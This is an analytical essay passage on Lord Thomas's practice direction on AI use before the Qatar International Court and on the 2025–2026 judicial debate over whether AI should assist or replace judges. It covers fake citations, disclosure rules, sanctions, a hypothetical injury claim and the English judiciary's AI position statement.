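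The rules on evidence are not fully consistent. Paragraph 18 prohibits using AI to generate evidence. But paragraph 11 forbids only relying "solely" on AI to draft witness evidence, and paragraph 22 allows images and sound "generated or enhanced" by AI as long as the user discloses it. Thomas and Blair may have meant to ban invented facts while allowing help with wording, or an animation that illustrates what a witness described. If so, paragraph 18 is too broad. Someone who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a witness statement cannot tell from these paragraphs whether that is allowed.

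### Disclosure on request or a compulsory declaration

People do not have to declare their use of AI unless the court asks. The court can also require them to tell the other side if this is needed for fairness. They must be ready to identify the passages that contain AI-generated content and explain how they checked them, in an affidavit if necessary. The guidance goes slightly further, encouraging people to be open whenever AI has contributed to a document and advising them to keep records of their checks. These explanations come from the person who used the AI, whereas in the Lords Thomas had wanted people to be able to learn why a computer had decided against them.

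A compulsory declaration would have warned Sheppard to look closely at the two cases. It would also give judges a reason to check documents that look normal. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (November 2026) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases that year affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

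But a declaration would not show whether a citation was real. A dishonest lawyer could leave the declaration out, and an honest one might not know that it was required. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI for research, but said she might have read AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The direction also defines AI broadly, as computer systems that can do tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", so almost every document might need a declaration, and judges would soon stop paying attention to the declarations.

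It is probably enough to ask about citations when there is a doubt. The Registry began asking questions on 30 September and had the screenshots the next day, but it asked only because Sheppard had looked for *Doha Bank*. Requiring a link to or copy of every case cited would have exposed the problem sooner than any declaration about AI, and the direction does not require one.

The Supreme Court of Queensland (2025) instead requires every written submission to end with the name of the person responsible for it. Lawyers must give an individual's name, not just their firm's. Under this rule, nobody has to work out whether a search result counts as AI. Such a rule would also have made it harder for the Dubai lawyer to attribute the first email to his friend.

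Disclosure matters more for witness statements than for legal arguments, because no database can show whether the words are the witness's own. Bot Mutiny described an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep" and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement like that. The QFC Court's ban on AI-generated evidence might cover such a statement, but nobody would have to disclose how it was written unless the court asked. Compulsory disclosure applies only to AI-generated or enhanced images and sound. Requiring a declaration for witness statements would be a modest addition. In June 2026 Thomas spoke in London on a panel about AI and the authenticity of evidence, according to Zawya.

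### The threat to name lawyers

Thomas had promised stricter rules than these. His judgment said the direction would make clear that an advocate who cites a case without having examined it is in breach of duty. It also said the court would punish offenders, whether individual lawyers or firms, by naming them in full, and that "public disgrace" would follow.

The final direction requires someone to check each citation but does not expressly require the advocate to do it personally. It lists four possible consequences of misuse: the court may disregard the material, order the offender to pay costs, refer a lawyer to a regulator or begin contempt proceedings. It does not list naming the offender, and Thomas and Blair gave no reason for leaving this out.

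The court can probably still name people. The direction lists what misuse "may" lead to, which does not rule out other consequences, and Thomas treated anonymity as something he had to justify. But a lawyer could now argue that the court consulted on its rules and chose to leave out the threat of naming. The omission does have one advantage, since under automatic naming the court would not consider whether naming each future offender was proportionate, as it did for the Dubai lawyer. The direction could have kept that assessment and still warned lawyers that the court would normally name offenders.

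Law firms expected the court to carry out its threat. HSF Kramer said the court had been "more forgiving" because this was its first such case and the lawyer had apologised promptly, and predicted far harsher consequences next time. Sultan Al-Abdulla & Partners also thought the court was unlikely to be so lenient again. The firms mostly approved of the judgment, but HSF Kramer doubted whether new rules and guidance would be enough to curb the misuse of AI.

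Experience in the UK supports that doubt. In *Ayinde*, in June 2025, the court named lawyers and referred them to their regulators. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of confirmed and suspected false citations in UK cases. His count had reached 76 by 3 September 2026 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and reached 100 on 28 October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), an increase of about three a week. The rise shows that one prominent judgment was not enough to stop the problem, but it does not prove that naming lawyers fails, since more people are using AI and judges are looking harder for its mistakes.

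Courts have continued to add sanctions. In August 2026 the president of Ireland's High Court issued a practice direction under which fake citations can lead to costs orders (The Irish Times, *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations*, 2026). In November the European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer whose AI-drafted submissions cited non-existent cases (The Irish Times, *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions*, 2026). Heavier penalties may not deter a lawyer who believes the case is real, because that lawyer does not expect to be punished. They are more likely to work by giving firms a reason to make checking routine.

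No later QFC Court decision appears to apply the direction. The judgments listed for November 2026 on QICDRC's *Court of First Instance* page included costs assessments, settlements and a few other claims, with no sign of a dispute about AI. This is weak evidence of deterrence because the court is so small. Even without the direction, if fake-citation cases arose at random and averaged one a year, there would be about a 37 per cent chance of having none in a given year.

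## Whether AI should assist or replace judges: his position in the debate of 2025 and 2026

Thomas's rules in Qatar cover the use of AI by litigants and lawyers. He has been less specific about AI doing a judge's work. In his reported remarks since 2024, he has welcomed AI as a help to courts, but he does not appear to have said directly whether a machine should decide a case. Other senior British judges gave conflicting answers to that question in 2025 and 2026.

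### His remarks on AI in the courts, 2024 to 2026

*Artificial intelligence and the judiciary* (Thomas, 2024), a sixteen-page chapter, is the obvious place to look for his answer. It appeared in Shetreet and Chodosh's *Judicial Independence*, among chapters on measuring and evaluating courts. His argument there should take precedence over anything inferred from his shorter remarks.

In April 2024 his court in Doha hosted the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts (SIFoCC), a network of courts that he helped to found in 2016 and whose steering group he chairs. According to SIFoCC's *Report of the Fifth Full Meeting* (2025), he was scheduled to welcome the delegates for five minutes, and three other judges chaired the session on AI, which included a short address by ChatGPT. In his reflections on the meeting in QICDRC's *SIFoCC 5th Full Meeting* (2024), he wrote that AI had "profound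 implications for society as a whole", that courts therefore had to be aware of its possible effects, and that his own court would pay particular attention to its use.

He was more positive that November, a few days before his first speech on the data bill in the Lords. Gulf Times' *QICDRC, HBKU College of Law discuss global commerce* (2024) reported him as saying that courts needed to embrace technologies like AI in commercial cases, and that technology "can enhance judgments without sacrificing quality". The word "enhance" suggests that a judge would still write the judgment, though one verb in a press report is weak evidence.

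In June 2025 Lord Thomas sat on a panel in London with Sir Colin Birss, then deputy head of civil justice. TheNigeriaLawyer's *Fake Citations* reported that the panel blamed fake citations mainly on lawyers who fail to check their work. Birss said that people may use AI to summarise documents only after reading them.

When Thomas returned to the same London event in June 2026, he was asked how to stop AI-generated claims from overwhelming the courts. According to the Law Gazette, he wanted commercial courts around the world to share what they know about abuses of AI, because "the tricks that are used in one place" soon turn up in another. He thought courts and regulators could control law firms if they were prepared to be tough. He was more worried about people without lawyers, since AI lets them bring claims at almost no cost. He recalled that lawyers had feared email would bring more material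 than they could handle, and he was sure that AI could help "to control the avalanche".

Thomas did not say whether AI should control the avalanche of claims by sorting them, spotting the hopeless ones or deciding them. His other statements suggest that he would probably accept AI that helps a judge find, sort and summarise material. In the Lords, he sought reasons and human intervention for decisions by companies and public bodies, and he would presumably want at least as much protection in court. But a right to human intervention can take effect after a machine has made the first decision, so these remarks do not rule out letting a machine decide first.

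### Which cases, and who chooses

Sir Geoffrey Vos spoke in this debate as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) asked whether AI could generate judgments and answered "of course it can". The hard question, he said, was what it should be used for. He said nobody had been able to tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages from the many decided cases, since it would take a couple of minutes and the wait for a judge might be two years.

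Six months later, Vos (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, added a prediction. He told Scottish judges that economics made it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. At first both sides would have to agree, but he expected agreement to become automatic once people saw how much quicker and cheaper the machine was. He also said that people should give up a human decision only with "fully informed consent" and after Parliament had debated the matter and changed the law.

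It is hard to have both. A claimant who needs the money and faces a two-year wait for a judge has little choice, while an insurance company with thousands of claims can easily wait. Vos saw part of this problem himself and warned that courts with large backlogs may adopt machine decisions without asking whether they suit the type of case.

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, expects the backlog to get worse. In *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), he predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people who can now get free legal advice and a passable draft from a chatbot in seconds. A judge needs far longer to read the draft. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year and no longer do, so he doubted that taxpayers would fund enough extra judges. He concluded that the courts will have to use AI themselves.

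Briggs considered whether AI should replace judges a "democratic question" that judges should not settle. He guessed that the average taxpayer might let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human if the case put their liberty, home, access to their children or solvency at risk. He thought the threshold would be hard to define and might move.

Briggs and Thomas may disagree about court fees. Thomas said that one thing to look at, for people without lawyers, was how courts charge for access, but he did not call for higher fees. Briggs said that courts cannot and should not hold back the tide by raising fees, and cited the Supreme Court's Unison decision. Thomas also said that common-law judges can respond faster than legislatures, but he was discussing abusive claims, so the remark does not show that he would let judges decide whether to replace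 themselves.

Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment in *Ayinde*, is uneasy even about some of the ways AI might assist courts. Sharp (2025), in *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process*, accepted that AI could improve efficiency and access to justice, but warned that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the law's legitimacy without proper regulation. In a 2026 lecture, she turned to judicial independence. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports her fear that if courts buy and assess AI mainly for efficiency, the judiciary's constitutional function will be "subordinated to managerial objectives". Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* also reports her warning about Big Tech's power over courts that come to depend on a few systems.

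This objection applies even if a human judge signs every judgment, because a supplier's choices can affect which documents the judge sees first and what a summary leaves out. Briggs made the related point that the companies behind these systems are few, mostly American, and not bound by a judge's oath. Thomas's reported remarks on AI at the Doha and London events did not address this.

Vos and Sharp also approach sentencing differently. Vos asked whether an offender should be able to choose to be sentenced by a machine, and left the question open. In the 2026 lecture, published as *Without Fear or Favour*, Sharp called sentencing "an art, not a science" and said that judges are not robots, "or at least not yet".

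Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, would not allow any threshold below which AI could replace a judge, even for minor disputes. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he considers AI valuable for managing and summarising large amounts of material, but would never let it displace human judging.

### A £5,000 claim

In an invented case, a pastry cook slips on a wet shop floor and breaks her wrist. The shop admits fault, so the only dispute is about money. A program compares her medical report with past awards and values the claim at £5,000.

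This is the sort of case Vos had in mind. The program gives her an answer today, and if one judge would have given her £4,400 and another £5,600, it also stops her award from depending on which judge she gets. Vos cited a recent report by a French legal group, Le Club des Juristes, which recommended considering algorithms for injury compensation.

Consistency is worth less if the program is consistently wrong. Suppose it sets every award £500 too low. Over 1,000 claims, claimants would lose £500,000 in total, whereas different judges' mistakes would partly cancel out. No single award would look strange, and hardly anyone would pay for an appeal to recover £500. Vos's first reason for hesitating was that a court is everyone's last resort, with little hope of correction afterwards. One remedy would be to keep sending a random sample of claims to judges and compare the results.

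An experiment with a much graver case gives some idea of how machines and judges differ. For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, and changing its instructions did little to make it behave more like the judges.

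Anyone who wants courts to apply the law rather than their own discretion, as Lord Bingham did, might prefer the model on this evidence. Vos's second reason for hesitating was that machines may never fully reproduce human empathy and insight. The experiment is consistent with that worry, but it also suggests that empathy disadvantages unlikeable people with good legal arguments. The sample of 31 judges, about eight for each version, is too small to show that judges ignore precedent, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

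Some people want a hearing as much as a result. James Allsop, a former chief justice of the Federal Court of Australia, told the Doha meeting about an Iranian asylum seeker who said it did not matter whether he won, because the judge had treated him with such respect. Allsop thought a machine might one day mimic judging, but called this "hardly the point". The chapter *AI in the Courtroom* also lists not being heard among the risks of judicial AI, and argues that human dignity strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process.

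The cook may not care about any of this, because the shop has admitted fault and she would probably rather have the money. She would care a great deal if the shop had accused her of faking the fall, even if the claim were still for £5,000. A threshold based only on the value of the claim would not distinguish the two cases.

The program would also miss new points of law. Vos's third reason was that an AI decision reflects the state of intelligence at one moment, without developing human thought. Perhaps no past award dealt with a cook who can still work but has lost the fine touch that her reputation depended on. The program would look for the nearest past award, while a judge might recognise a new kind of loss, and later courts might follow. New points can arise as easily in low-value claims as in high-value ones, so someone would have to check for them before the program decided a case.

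### If the machine gives good reasons

The program might also write a judgment that cites three earlier awards, explains why the cook's injury falls between the second and the third, and adds a sum for her trade. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, accepts that AI already sounds like a judge when it presents facts and states the law, but disputes that it can take on the role effectively.

Thomas's request in the Lords was more limited. He wanted people to be able to understand why a decision had gone as it did. This judgment would largely meet that request. The cook could look up the three awards and argue that one of them involved a milder fracture. The text may not describe the model's calculation, but an appeal court cannot observe a judge's thinking either, and works from the written reasons. If the award's validity depended on those reasons, the court could review it in much the same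 way.

Written reasons are less useful when the case depends on whom to believe. A program can generate a fluent explanation of why either side's witness was unconvincing, and Sharp's "black box" objection is strongest in these cases. Good reasons in individual cases can also hide bias across many cases, which Thomas's commission feared in 2019. If the program awarded women slightly lower damages than men for the same injury, each judgment might read well, and the bias would show up only in the statistics.

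Thomas also wanted a right to human intervention. If the judgment listed the cook as an office worker, she could point out the mistake and a judge could correct the award. If 50 of every 1,000 claimants asked for a judge, judges would hear 50 cases instead of 1,000.

The value of the right depends on what the judge does. Briggs asked whether litigants would really be getting a human judge if the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft. He also doubted that judges would keep their skills as reviewers. A judge who starts from £5,000 may well stay close to it. A fresh decision by a judge who has not seen the program's figure would be a stronger safeguard, but it would cost more, and Thomas has not said whether he would require it.

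Existing law may determine whether AI can replace judges. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos said most people doubt a machine could be one. He also thought Article 22 of the GDPR seemed to prevent automated decisions affecting legal rights. By then the UK had replaced its own version of Article 22, despite Thomas's objections.

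### The judges' statement and the Crown Court trials

In October 2026 Birss issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out a common policy for the judges of England and Wales. It covers how judges use AI, who governs that use, the safeguards and how the judiciary will keep its approach under review. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, AI may support the work of the courts but may not replace judicial decision-making. The incoming Master of the Rolls called the approach "cautious but positive", as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

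For now, the judiciary has not adopted the machine-made routine decisions that Vos expects. Its policy is also stricter about human involvement than Thomas was in the Lords. He asked for a person to be available when it mattered, whereas under the statement a judge makes the decision in the first place. The policy is under review, though, and a later version could change this requirement.

The line between support and replacement is also unclear. Briggs pointed to a tax tribunal judge who said in a 2025 decision that he had used AI to help produce it. If a judge asks for a first draft and changes a few words, it is hard to say who decided. Briggs wanted "complete transparency" about this. He noted that judges in Brazil may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record every use.

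Thomas has addressed the disclosure of AI use only by lawyers, not by judges. Under his Qatar practice direction, the court can make a lawyer explain how AI contributed to a document, but a litigant has no equivalent right to ask the judge about AI use. His demand in the Lords that people should understand decisions about them would support such a right, though he has not proposed one.

The government wants judges to have more help. To tackle record backlogs, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). Sharp had said that the court's open caseload doubled between 2019 and 2025. The Ministry of Justice plans to try using AI to analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial (Scottish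 Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*).

This is close to what Thomas wanted from computers in 2014, when he complained about a judge putting papers in order by hand. It also fits his hope of controlling the avalanche, although he was speaking about civil claims. It is unclear, however, how much time the assistants can safely save. If a summary omits a statement that helps the defence, a judge who has read the file will notice. Birss's rule that judges should read the file first would therefore protect the defendant, but it would also use up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

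Identifying cases that are ready for trial can affect how long a defendant waits in prison or a victim waits to give evidence, even though it seems like an administrative task. If court staff follow the software's list without checking it, the software in effect decides who waits. By the standard Thomas set in the Lords, defendants and victims should be able to find out why their case is not on the list and ask a person to look again, though he has not said this about the Crown Court.
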